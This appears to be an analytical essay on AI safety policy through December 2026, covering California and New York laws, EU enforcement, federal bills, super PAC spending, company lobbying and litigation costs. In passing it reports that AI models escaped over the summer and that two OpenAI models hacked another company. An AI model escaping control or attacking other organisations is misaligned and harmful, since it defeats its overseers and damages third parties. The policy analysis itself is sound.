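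In both California and New York, the governor removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and kept the duty to disclose. Advocates got the parts of their bills that burdened developers least. Anthropic's revisions to its own policy follow the same pattern, which suggests that commercial pressure influences governors too.

The European Union went further with its AI Act, which applies to any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce "systemic" risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. These duties nearly disappeared in late 2023, when France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation instead, but the Act that the European Parliament passed in March 2024 included them.

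The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk or take the model off the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $60 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $1.8 billion, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California.

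Some companies responded before the Commission had any of these powers. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a voluntary code on how to comply with the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The three that signed in full already had safety policies, so their signing is better evidence that large fines get companies' attention than that fines make models safer. It would be unreasonable to expect much more after only four months of enforcement.

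### Attempts to override the states

Opponents of state AI laws have tried to get rid of them all at once through preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. In December Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law.

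The next attempt at preemption was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published on 4 June 2026. It would override state laws on AI development for three years and, in return, set federal rules for frontier developers, according to Roll Call (2026). The Institute for Law & AI reports that Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would support preemption. Trahan said the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had persuaded her to act.

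The House Democrats' commission on AI came out against the draft within hours, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The White House was a problem from the other side because it was sceptical of any strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). In July the same two members and four others introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require independent audits and incident reports, and set uniform national standards to avoid what Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) calls a patchwork of state regulations.

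By December Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act so that it would no longer override stronger state laws, and Obernolte had not formally joined the new version. The two other major bills wouldn't override stronger state laws either. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

State laws may have done more good in these negotiations than in California. A member of Congress who wanted to remove them had to offer federal safety rules in exchange, and without SB 53 there would have been much less to trade. This is an inference from the order of events, and Trahan's own explanation was Mythos. Still, a weak state law can do more good than its provisions would achieve on their own if companies badly want to replace it.

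### The bills before Congress in December 2026

All three major bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in who does the testing and how much a developer has to prove.

| Bill | Sponsors | Who tests the models | Conditions for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan (Democrat) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
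| MONITOR Act | Schiff (Democrat) | Independent organisations | The government must approve the model |
| SAFE AI Act | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The model must meet federal standards |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest bill. Under it, evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release, which would cover incidents like the one in July. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions against other people. The regulator could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require a certain amount of human oversight, so it could in effect ban fully automated AI research, which no earlier bill attempted.

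*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a bill that its sponsors say would set minimum standards that states could exceed. The outline, released on 19 November, proposes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model. A discussion draft followed about two weeks later, but the sponsors have not yet formally introduced the bill.

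All three bills are still far from becoming law. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and every bill it has not passed lapses. Sponsors will then have to reintroduce their bills, get them through committees and both chambers, find 60 votes in the Senate if opponents try to block them, and persuade Trump to sign. Democrats will control Congress, which helps with the committees but not much with the 60 votes. So far, one Republican has put her name to one of the bills.

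Even if the SAFE AI Act passed, most of its measures would not start until 18 months after it became law. If Trump signed it at the end of June 2027, they would start at the end of December 2028. The emergency power to halt a model would apply almost at once, and it may be the most valuable part of the bill for anyone who expects dangerous systems within two years.

The White House has moved faster than Congress, but its agreements with AI companies are not binding. In September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with it. In early December, they agreed to form internal teams to monitor model safety and hire external auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for technical safety controls by the end of January. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline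 for finishing their work.

If all six companies meet these deadlines, the accord will have changed the conduct of more developers in four months than SB 53 did in a year. But the president obtained the promises informally and can stop asking about them. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said in November that staff at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre were reporting informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about the centre's independence. That arrangement would make it easier for a government to favour one company or punish another. A statute could at least specify who makes the decision and on what grounds.

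Advocates can't claim much of the credit for the accord either. The government had opposed strict rules in June and made this agreement after models escaped over the summer. This is a common pattern in regulation: a disaster or near miss creates demand for rules, and whoever has a draft ready supplies them. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, describes Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal pressing for a vote on an AI bill they already had.

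### What $79 million bought in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy in 2026. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with about $100 million, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, started a few months later and wants stronger safeguards.

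AI super PACs spent a combined $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a count reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

Most of the money went into primaries, where the two networks spent $50.7 million. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that $21.3 million of this, or 42 percent, went toward supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who was running for the Democratic nomination in New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future wanted to make an example of him, while Public First wanted to show that a legislator could write an AI safety law and survive politically. Stan gives slightly higher figures of more than $8.1 million against Bores and about $15 million for him. The two counts may include different groups or filings.

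Bores lost in June, finishing second to Micah Lasher. His loss is weak evidence that industry money can buy a seat, since his side spent nearly twice as much as the other, or that voters reject AI safety, since Lasher campaigned on it too. One primary isn't enough to tell whether the attacks hurt Bores and Public First's money only partly made up for it, or whether neither mattered much next to endorsements and local loyalties.

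After that the networks became cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Its largest effort in a competitive race was the $4.8 million its affiliates spent supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans that either network backed in the closest races lost too.

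The election results are weak evidence that AI money failed, although Sam Altman said in October that it was clearly not working and Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. Democrats won control of Congress in the same election, so Republicans in close races were likely to lose whoever paid for their advertisements. A simple count of wins and losses is also nearly worthless, because the networks didn't pick their candidates at random. A group that gives only to safe seats, for example, can win almost every race without changing any of the results.

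Giving to safe seats makes more sense as a way to buy access, since a member of Congress who was going to win anyway may still take a donor's call. The money can also make legislators afraid to oppose the donors. Leading the Future followed the example of Fairshake, a super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to punish critics of cryptocurrency and reward its supporters. If this works, legislators decide not to write some bills, an effect that election results don't show.

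If the $8.1 million was meant to frighten legislators away from regulating AI, there is some evidence that it did not work this time. Within six months of Bores's defeat, members of Congress had proposed the three strongest frontier AI bills so far, none of which would override stronger state laws. State legislators may be easier to frighten because they have smaller campaign budgets.

Public opinion seems to have mattered more than either network. On the same day in November, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Sanders said that AI had become a major campaign issue nationwide. In a poll for Transformer, which Hashim edits, voters said they wanted the next president to support an AI slowdown. This evidence weakens the objection that nobody votes on AI.

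Advocates who worry about catastrophe should be careful with this support. Much of the anger concerns electricity, land and jobs. A town that refuses a data centre may just send it to the next county, and a politician can satisfy many of these voters without doing anything about loss of control. The anger helps pass safety laws only if someone does the ordinary lobbying needed to get a bill that addresses both these voters' concerns and loss of control.

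### The Center for AI Policy and the case for more advocates

The Center for AI Policy tried this kind of lobbying before most of Congress was interested, and closed in 2025 for lack of money. Its output was respectable for a small group. Besides its 400 meetings, it ran eight briefings that reached more than 150 congressional staffers, and it endorsed about a dozen bills. Congressional offices accepted its edits to their draft bills three times, including one that gave a safety office more power, but no bill based on its own model law passed.

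The group made its own mistakes. It hired too fast, its staff disagreed about how to pursue its mission, and two founding members left early. A donor who saw this had reason to hesitate. But the donors also had doubts about advocacy in general. They feared that a clumsy group would use up politicians' patience or make AI safety look like one party's cause. Research rarely backfires like that, because a bad paper usually just goes unread.

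One former employee roughly estimated that people concerned about AI risk spend about $800 million a year on safety work of all kinds, including about $20 million, or 2.5 percent, on direct advocacy. The true share could be anywhere from 1 to 15 percent. If the central estimate is right, Public First spent three quarters as much on Bores as the whole field spends on direct advocacy in a normal year.

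The group's director had argued for moving people and money from research to advocacy. He estimated that US AI governance has about three researchers for every advocate, and he thought the ratio should be reversed. The main problem is that executives get most of the rewards from releasing a model early and bear little of the harm if it goes wrong. Researchers already understand this, so another paper about it changes nothing. Someone has to persuade legislators to change the incentives, and a typical congressional staffer has perhaps 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI.

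He also argued that waiting would not help, because AI was changing faster each year and a law would only become harder to design. Critics said that nobody yet knew which rules would work, or that any rule would soon be out of date, but he thought some measures, such as independent audits and whistleblower protections, were clearly better than nothing. He estimated that his group's proposals would cost the whole industry about $1 billion a year.

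He weighed this cost against the value of preventing a disaster. At $1 million per life, a 0.1 percent chance of preventing a billion deaths is worth $1 trillion. This is a good answer to the objection that audits are too expensive, but a much worse guide to where a donor should give, because it applies equally to anything with a 0.1 percent chance of preventing the disaster. Safety researchers and AI company founders can use the same calculation to justify their own work.

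California's experience also casts some doubt on the claim that research has already served its purpose. The governor vetoed SB 1047 partly on the grounds that it lacked an empirical basis, and SB 53 followed a report by experts. Some of that was surely political cover for a governor who wanted a weaker bill, but advocates needed that cover, and only researchers could provide it. On the other hand, the expert group would not have existed without SB 1047, which advocates had pushed through the legislature.

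The argument is stronger as a claim about where the next dollar should go than about the right ratio. On the estimate above, moving 5 percent of the money for other safety work to advocacy would add $39 million and nearly triple advocacy's budget. Losing one project in twenty would not seriously harm safety research. Tripling the number of competent people who meet with congressional offices could make a real difference, especially in 2027, when all three bills must be reintroduced.

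Events after the group closed support its director in one respect. He planned to have a law ready and wait for a crisis. The crisis came in 2026, about a year after the money ran out, and Schiff's bill has licences and independent checks much like those in the group's model law. If donors had paid for another 18 months, experienced people would have been in place when congressional offices started calling. But Congress arrived at similar ideas without them. Other groups may have filled the gap, or frightening incidents may matter so much more than lobbying that the closure made little difference.

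The director was probably also right that advocates should seek support from both parties. He thought they were wrong to seek an executive order from Biden that had no Republican support, because it did little to reduce the danger and gave Republicans a reason to oppose the next proposal. His rule was to endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties. Of the three bills now before Congress, only the SAFE AI Act meets that rule.

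A shortage of people would soon limit what more money could achieve. Most advocates in the field have at least ten years' experience. When the group closed, more than ten programmes trained newcomers for AI safety research, but none prepared them to go straight into advocacy. A donor who tripled the budget in January would mostly be bidding for the same few lobbyists, and a new training programme probably wouldn't produce useful graduates until after the next Congress had started voting.

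## Does running a frontier company help or harm political work?

Frontier companies have experienced people and money that advocacy groups lack. Someone who mainly wants better laws might therefore build or join a company first and campaign from there.

### What a company can add

A developer has technical evidence that is hard for outsiders to get. It knows how long a training run takes, when a dangerous ability first shows up in tests, and which safeguards its own staff have broken. A legislator without this information can easily write a rule that sounds strict but checks the wrong thing.

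A company can also show that a rule is workable by following it before anyone has to. If most companies in an industry say that written safety plans would cripple them, a successful company that has one is good evidence against that claim.

Officials tend to listen to large employers. Reporters take notice when a company asks to be regulated, because it is less expected than an advocacy group endorsing an AI safety bill.

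Building frontier systems also makes founders and staff rich, and they can give the money to campaigns. If Anthropic is worth $1 trillion, the shares its founders have pledged to give away are worth roughly $78 billion. One percent of that is nearly 40 times the estimated $20 million a year that now goes to direct advocacy.

### What it can cost

The most obvious harm is a conflict of interest. A company gains from rules that burden its rivals more than itself, and loses from rules that slow it down. Even honest managers can find the arguments against the second kind of rule more persuasive.

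People may also suspect *regulatory capture*, in which rules or regulators serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Even a mistaken suspicion does damage, because opponents can dismiss a good rule as a "moat" that protects the company from competitors.

Softened positions are harder to spot. A company asks for rules it can accept, and legislators may assume that no reasonable person would want stricter ones, especially if the company is well known for caring about safety. Advocates who ask for more then look extreme.

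Companies also hire people away from the groups and agencies that are supposed to check them.

### What Anthropic won on SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, is the best-documented test. In a letter of 23 July that year, Anthropic (2024) told legislators that it did not support the bill "in its current form" but would if they made all the changes it requested. It wanted developers to publish safety plans and decide for themselves what went into them. With few exceptions, the state would punish developers only for missing or dishonest plans. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability.

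Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, amended it in mid-August. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the changes listed in Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* and with Anthropic's later account. Calvin worked for one of the bill's sponsors at the time.

| Anthropic's request | Did it get this? |
|---|---|
| Abolish the planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division | Yes, though an existing agency took over three of its duties |
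| Limit penalties before any harm has happened | Mostly, but the attorney general could still seek court orders |
| Make the quality of a safety plan count when courts decide liability | Yes |
| Stop requiring developers to fix their detailed tests before training | Yes, they could record them before release instead |
| Drop a rule requiring uniform prices for compute and models | Yes |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | No |
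| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report incidents | No |
| Narrow the protection for whistleblowers | Only slightly, for contractors |

A developer's knowledge was most useful in the change to testing. Anthropic explained that a training run can last months, so nobody can list every later test in advance. It also noticed that the draft might have prevented outsiders from testing a model until someone had tested it. Legislators could hardly have learned this from an advocacy group that had no models.

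The biggest change, the removal of the proposed regulator, had much less to do with technical knowledge. Anthropic argued that the new agency would have a broad, vague mandate and no first-hand experience of building frontier models. That is true of almost any new regulator, and agencies usually make up for their lack of experience by hiring people who have it. The pricing rule is a more awkward case. Anthropic was probably right that uniform prices had little to do with catastrophes, but it also had a commercial reason to say so, because it both rents compute and sells models.

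Wiener told Pluribus News that he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" from Anthropic, which he called a world leader on innovation and safety. He clearly respected the company. Consumer Watchdog described the same amendments less favorably in its headline, *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor*. Other companies, academics and open-source developers had also lobbied, so Anthropic doesn't deserve all the credit or blame.

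In return, the advocates got a lukewarm letter. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was "not certain of this". Anthropic helped the bill's supporters most by writing that the law would probably be "a feasible compliance burden for companies like ours". This contradicted other developers' warnings, and Anthropic could say it with authority because it had already applied its own safety policy to two product launches.

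The amendments didn't prevent the veto, so the advocates had given up their regulator and still had no law. Without the amendments, the bill might have died earlier, in the legislature. But a company that wins most of what it asks for could reasonably offer firmer support in return.

### The other companies

On the same day as Anthropic's second letter, OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that it opposed SB 1047. It mainly argued that national security and competition with China required federal rules "rather than a patchwork of state laws". It also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave California. Wiener answered that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). His complaint was fair, because OpenAI had as much technical evidence as Anthropic and used almost none of it.

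In their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047*, former OpenAI employees Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) noted that Congress had no plans to act and that leaving California would not free a developer from the bill. They contrasted OpenAI's opposition to the bill with Anthropic's specific requests, though they disagreed with some of those requests too. Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, said it was a tough call but that California should probably pass the bill.

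Employees can help a bill even when their employer doesn't. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* reports that 113 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter supporting SB 1047, and 37 of them worked for companies opposing it. Legislators could take these signatures seriously because the signatories risked annoying their own managers. However, people can provide this evidence by working at an existing company, so it is a poor reason to found a new one.

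### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Anthropic was more enthusiastic about SB 53, the disclosure law that California passed after the veto. It endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it, and KQED reports that Anthropic was the first large AI company to do so. Anthropic (2025) praised the bill for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047 and said the bill would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many of its rivals already followed.

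Several developers already met the law's requirements, so legislators could be confident that developers could comply. This made a company's support useful, but it also limited the value of that support, because the law required little that was new.

SB 53 closely resembles Anthropic's proposal of July 2024. It requires developers to publish safety plans, lets them decide what the plans contain, and penalizes them for breaking the plans. It creates no new regulator and, in most cases, gives developers 15 days to report an incident. But it omits liability for catastrophes, which Anthropic had called the core of its proposal. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of SB 53 to technology industry lobbying. Anthropic's endorsement listed three ways to improve the law later, but did not include liability. A year earlier, the company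 had warned that disclosure alone might let developers publish very weak plans and face only public disapproval. Anthropic seems to have softened its position, though it may simply have expected another veto if the bill included liability.

In August 2025, OpenAI instead proposed that California treat a developer as compliant with state law if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code and had already agreed to work with the federal agency, so these voluntary agreements would have replaced its duties under state law. It got a small part of what it asked for, as California can accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents.

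New York's RAISE Act is the least flattering case for Anthropic. After the legislature passed the original version in June 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder who led the company's policy work, said its definitions were unclear and objected to its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. He also said New York could impose "multi-million dollar fines" for "minor, technical violations", which he called a real risk to smaller companies. Alex Bores, the bill's co-author, replied that it covered only developers that spent more than $100 million on compute for final training runs. He added that courts normally reserve the largest fines for severe violations, and that financial companies already had to report cyberattacks within 72 hours.

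Bores had the stronger argument, because a company that spends $100 million on training is not small. Clark's remark also let opponents of the bill quote the developer best known for safety. Yet Amodei wrote a year later that Anthropic had helped to pass the RAISE Act. Clark's remark and Amodei's account can both be accurate, because the governor had weakened the bill by then. OpenAI also welcomed the signed version, while its president helped to fund the campaign against Bores.

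On these bills, companies supported disclosure and resisted rules that would let a state stop them. Anthropic followed the same pattern, though it acted earlier than its rivals and argued in more detail.

### From disclosure to the aviation model

In June 2026 Amodei asked for much more in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which proposed regulating frontier models roughly as the US Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Outside experts would have to test every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if a model failed. Developers would also have to meet strong security standards and report serious incidents promptly.

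Amodei explained that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law would probably have imposed pointless duties and missed the real risks. Disclosure would supply the evidence for a better law. He now thought Mythos had settled the question. He conceded that disclosure laws had never been enough, but said they had "felt like all that was possible".

There is some evidence that this change of view was sincere. In its August 2024 letter, Anthropic had predicted that prescriptive rules could make sense "in as little as 2-3 years", and Amodei called for them slightly earlier than that. But the delay had a drawback. Anthropic had helped to remove a specialist regulator from SB 1047, and by 2026 California had no such agency with two years' experience. It seems unlikely that California would have had one anyway, since Newsom vetoed even the milder version of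 the bill.

Karpf, a political communication scholar, doubts that Amodei should have such influence at all. Writing in September, after Amodei had called for slowing frontier AI development, Karpf granted that Amodei probably means what he says. But he thought Anthropic should not set the pace of a race it was leading. He argued that Amodei wants regulation "only of the sort that gives Anthropic a comparative advantage", such as a law requiring rivals to run the tests Anthropic already runs. He would prefer regulators to enforce existing law more aggressively and hold companies liable for the harm their products cause.

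Karpf goes too far in saying that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Amodei's June proposal would let the government keep a product off the market, and the leading company has the most to lose from that. Tests for automated research would probably affect Anthropic before most of its rivals, because Claude already writes most of its own code. Karpf's objection is stronger on details such as who does the testing. Amodei would accept private testers that the government authorises, and they would have a reason to be lenient if developers choose and pay them.

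A law can also be necessary and still benefit the companies that propose it. If audit and security requirements cost each developer $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend less than 0.1 percent of its revenue on them, based on its third-quarter pace. A developer with $500 million in revenue, the threshold in SB 53, would spend 10 percent.

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, who thought the extra costs could create a moat against competitors. OpenAI had made the same point against regulation a year earlier, writing that "early-stage teams often cannot" absorb compliance costs. Kimura added that the safeguards might still be needed, and they probably were, since two of OpenAI's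 models had just hacked another company.

*California enacts new AI auditing laws* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI also supported two Californian laws on AI auditing, which a software trade association opposed. One requires the state to set up a register of auditors by 2029 and allows only registered auditors to do the audits it covers. The obvious way to limit regulatory capture is to ask whether people with no stake in the company want the same rule. Independent experts and former employees had asked for outside audits well before OpenAI did.

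### When a leading producer helped

The treaty that saved the ozone layer is the most encouraging precedent. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The American company DuPont was the largest producer, with about a quarter of the world market. It promised to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed they were harmful, and then spent about a decade opposing regulation.

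DuPont changed its position in 1986, a year after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. It supported international limits on CFCs and said that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if there was a market for them. This mattered because other producers had claimed that no substitutes were available. The next year, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. In March 1988 DuPont refused three senators' request to honour its old promise, but later that month, after a scientific panel confirmed wider ozone loss, it announced that it would stop making CFCs. Governments agreed on a full phase-out in 1990.

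DuPont's support was most useful once scientists had established the danger of CFCs and regulation was already likely. The company expected American rules and preferred a treaty that would also bind its foreign competitors. AI companies have a similar motive when they ask for one federal law instead of fifty state laws. DuPont's knowledge of substitutes then made it easier for governments to agree on stricter limits.

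The comparison with DuPont fails because AI companies have different financial incentives. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue, and it could sell the substitutes to the same customers. Anthropic and OpenAI earn nearly all their revenue from the models that a strict law would restrict, and they have no safer product to replace them. Scientists could also measure ozone loss directly, whereas experts still disagree about how likely a loss of control over AI is. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so most had a good reason to join.

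If DuPont is any guide, AI companies will support tests and security standards, because they can sell a model that passes. We should expect less support for a cap on training, even from companies that believe the danger is real.

### The people companies hire

Dean Ball's move to OpenAI shows that a company can offer someone who works on policy a new team to lead. Ball was the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and then worked at a think tank. He agreed to lead OpenAI's new policy team in June 2026, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*.

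Ball explained why he was joining OpenAI in *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast recorded before he started. He compares frontier developers to the first modern banks, which became centres of power before governments knew how to regulate them. He expects companies to develop many of the rules for AI themselves, because the government lacks the expertise. He had worked in the White House and had good contacts outside it, but felt that he couldn't get beyond "abstract intuitions" without seeing the work from inside a company. His team is supposed to look six to twelve months ahead, which requires detailed knowledge of models that the public hasn't seen.

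Ball's best argument is that most regulation starts to apply when a company releases a model, while he expects many of the important decisions to come earlier, when the company lets a new model work on the company's own research. An outside expert may not know that the model exists. Two months after the news of Ball's hiring, OpenAI asked California to cover models in training. The request fits his concern, though the escapes in July are a more obvious explanation.

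Ball also secured the right to publish without OpenAI's review. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that in an October lecture at Harvard, he urged people to reject the industry's "silent consensus" that machines will inevitably replace humans as the driving force in society. That is some sign of independence, but publicly opposing OpenAI on a bill that mattered to its revenue would be a harder test.

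Ball's move to OpenAI hurts the organizations he left. In *Biography*, he lists advisory roles at several independent groups, including the evaluator METR. A paid OpenAI executive can't give such a group disinterested advice about OpenAI. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile profile by the watchdog Revolving Door Project, treats his career as an example of officials and companies exchanging staff. In November OpenAI also hired Dan Driscoll, a former Secretary of the Army, to advise on national security. Hires like these improve a company's standing with officials, but they may also make serving officials think about their own next job.

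Pay makes the problem worse for evaluators. Karpf says he keeps seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argues that an evaluator who works beside Anthropic's staff for a fifth of their pay will eventually apply to join them. Some people go the other way, as Joe Benton did when he left Anthropic for METR, but they have to accept less money.

### More money than advocates can use well

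Sales of AI company shares could soon end the shortage of money for advocacy. In *The Flood*, Leicht worries that most of the new money will go to the same few groups, because only they have lobbyists, super PACs and a reputation in Washington. Many prospective donors disagree with one another. For example, some want companies to keep their strongest models in-house, while others think public release is the safest way to learn about them. If one cluster of groups receives all the money, donors will fund positions they don't hold, and opponents will have a single target.

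Leicht thinks political spending often provokes an equal reaction. One side backs a candidate, the other attacks the candidate to deny that side a victory, and politicians learn to avoid the subject. In his view this happened to Bores, and congressional leaders have encouraged members not to take positions on AI. He would prefer many separate groups, including conservative groups, pro-technology groups and groups that want a pause. A Republican senator might listen to a national security group that shares his politics and ignore the same advice from a group with Democratic donors.

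Leicht's earlier *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch* traces this uniformity to the movement's reliance on a few funders, above all Open Philanthropy. These funders chose similar organisations, so one group's mistake now damages all of them. He cites the campaign for SB 1047, where the backlash hit groups that had little to do with it.

Leicht's main recent example is the Great American AI Act, the June 2026 draft that offered federal safety rules in exchange for overriding state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group connected to the super PAC network that Anthropic backs, ran advertisements against Lori Trahan, one of the draft's two authors. Leicht liked the draft and thought the advertisements would discourage other politicians from proposing compromises. The group was betting that a better deal would come later.

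The bet has partly succeeded so far, since the main bills before Congress in December would leave stronger state laws in place. But safety groups will need Republican votes in 2027, so Leicht's argument for having some groups that Republicans trust still seems sound.

The conflict of interest would remain even with more groups if all their donors owned shares in the same two or three companies. A conservative group and a progressive one could disagree on other issues but both hesitate to support a cap on training that would halve their donors' wealth. Staff who want to fund independent advocacy could reduce this problem by selling their shares first and giving several years' funding at once, with no right to take it back. Leicht urges them to tell potential grantees about their plans before the windfall arrives, because a new group needs time to hire trusted people and earn a reputation before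 Congress votes.

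## Can legal attack overwhelm a developer or a campaign?

Several years' funding would also help an advocacy group survive a *legal attack*, meaning a lawsuit, subpoena, investigation or government order that threatens an organisation's money, attention or freedom to operate. The term covers justified claims as well as malicious ones, because a bereaved family's strong case can endanger a company as much as a rival's weak one. Legal attacks have cost frontier developers billions of dollars since 2024, but none had forced a developer to close by December 2026.

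### How a lawsuit hurts the side that wins

In the United States each side usually pays its own lawyers, so a defendant can win and still be millions of dollars worse off. Much of the cost comes before trial, during discovery, when each side can demand the other's documents and question its leaders under oath. The most embarrassing documents may then become public, as OpenAI's founding emails did.

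A chief executive who has to testify can't send someone else. Customers may leave as soon as they hear about a case because they don't want to depend on a supplier that might lose. A plaintiff can also ask for an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. Even a small chance that a judge will block a company's plans can lead investors to wait or demand better terms.

Defendants often settle lawsuits they expect to win. Suppose a company thinks it has a 90 percent chance of winning, but losing would cost $30 billion. Its expected loss is $3 billion, so settling for $1.5 billion looks cheap. If losing would bankrupt the company, it has reason to pay even more.

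### A large settlement and a small subpoena

Authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for copying their books. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that training Claude on books was lawful, but that Anthropic had no right to build a library of pirated copies. Although Anthropic had won on the question that mattered most to its business, the case was still dangerous.

The judge let the authors sue as a group over as many as 7 million books. American law sets minimum damages of $750 for each infringed work, or $5.25 billion for 7 million, and allows up to $150,000 per work if the infringement was deliberate. The number of eligible works was much smaller, but Anthropic didn't want to leave the total to a jury. *Anthropic to Pay $1.5B Author Copyright Deal* (Levy, Soni and Ghaffary, 2025) reports that the company told the court it felt "inordinate pressure" to settle. In September 2025 it agreed to pay at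 least $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work, and to destroy the pirated datasets (MLex, 2025).

Claims Journal's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement for AI Downloads* (2025) reports that Anthropic had just raised $13 billion and was earning revenue at a rate of $5 billion a year, but was still unprofitable. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $65 billion the following May. The table compares the settlement with these figures. Its last two rows show what a subpoena might cost a charity, assuming 100 hours of a lawyer's time at $600 an hour and, as before, a budget of $200,000 per employee.

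| Cost | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| $1.5 billion settlement | Anthropic's latest funding round, $13 billion | 12% |
| $1.5 billion settlement | Anthropic's annual revenue rate at the time, $5 billion | 30% |
| $1.5 billion settlement | Anthropic's funding round of May 2026, $65 billion | 2% |
| $60,000 subpoena response | Budget of a ten-person charity, $2 million | 3% |
| $60,000 subpoena response | Budget of a two-person charity, $400,000 | 15% |

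On these assumptions, answering one subpoena would take a larger share of a two-person charity's annual budget than the settlement took of Anthropic's latest funding. The charity might have done nothing wrong and might not be a party to the case. Anthropic could also outgrow its loss, since in the third quarter of 2026 it was taking in $1.5 billion about every eight days.

However, wealth attracts lawsuits, because class-action lawyers usually earn a share of the payout and look for defendants that can afford a large one. A two-person charity is an unlikely target for a $1.5 billion claim. People who attack a charity through the courts are more likely to want its documents, or to keep it too busy to campaign.

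Legal costs may also protect large developers from new competitors. An expert told News From The States that the settlement would probably not hurt Anthropic's business much, but that other companies considering building their own models were preparing for similar legal fees.

### Claims by users and their families

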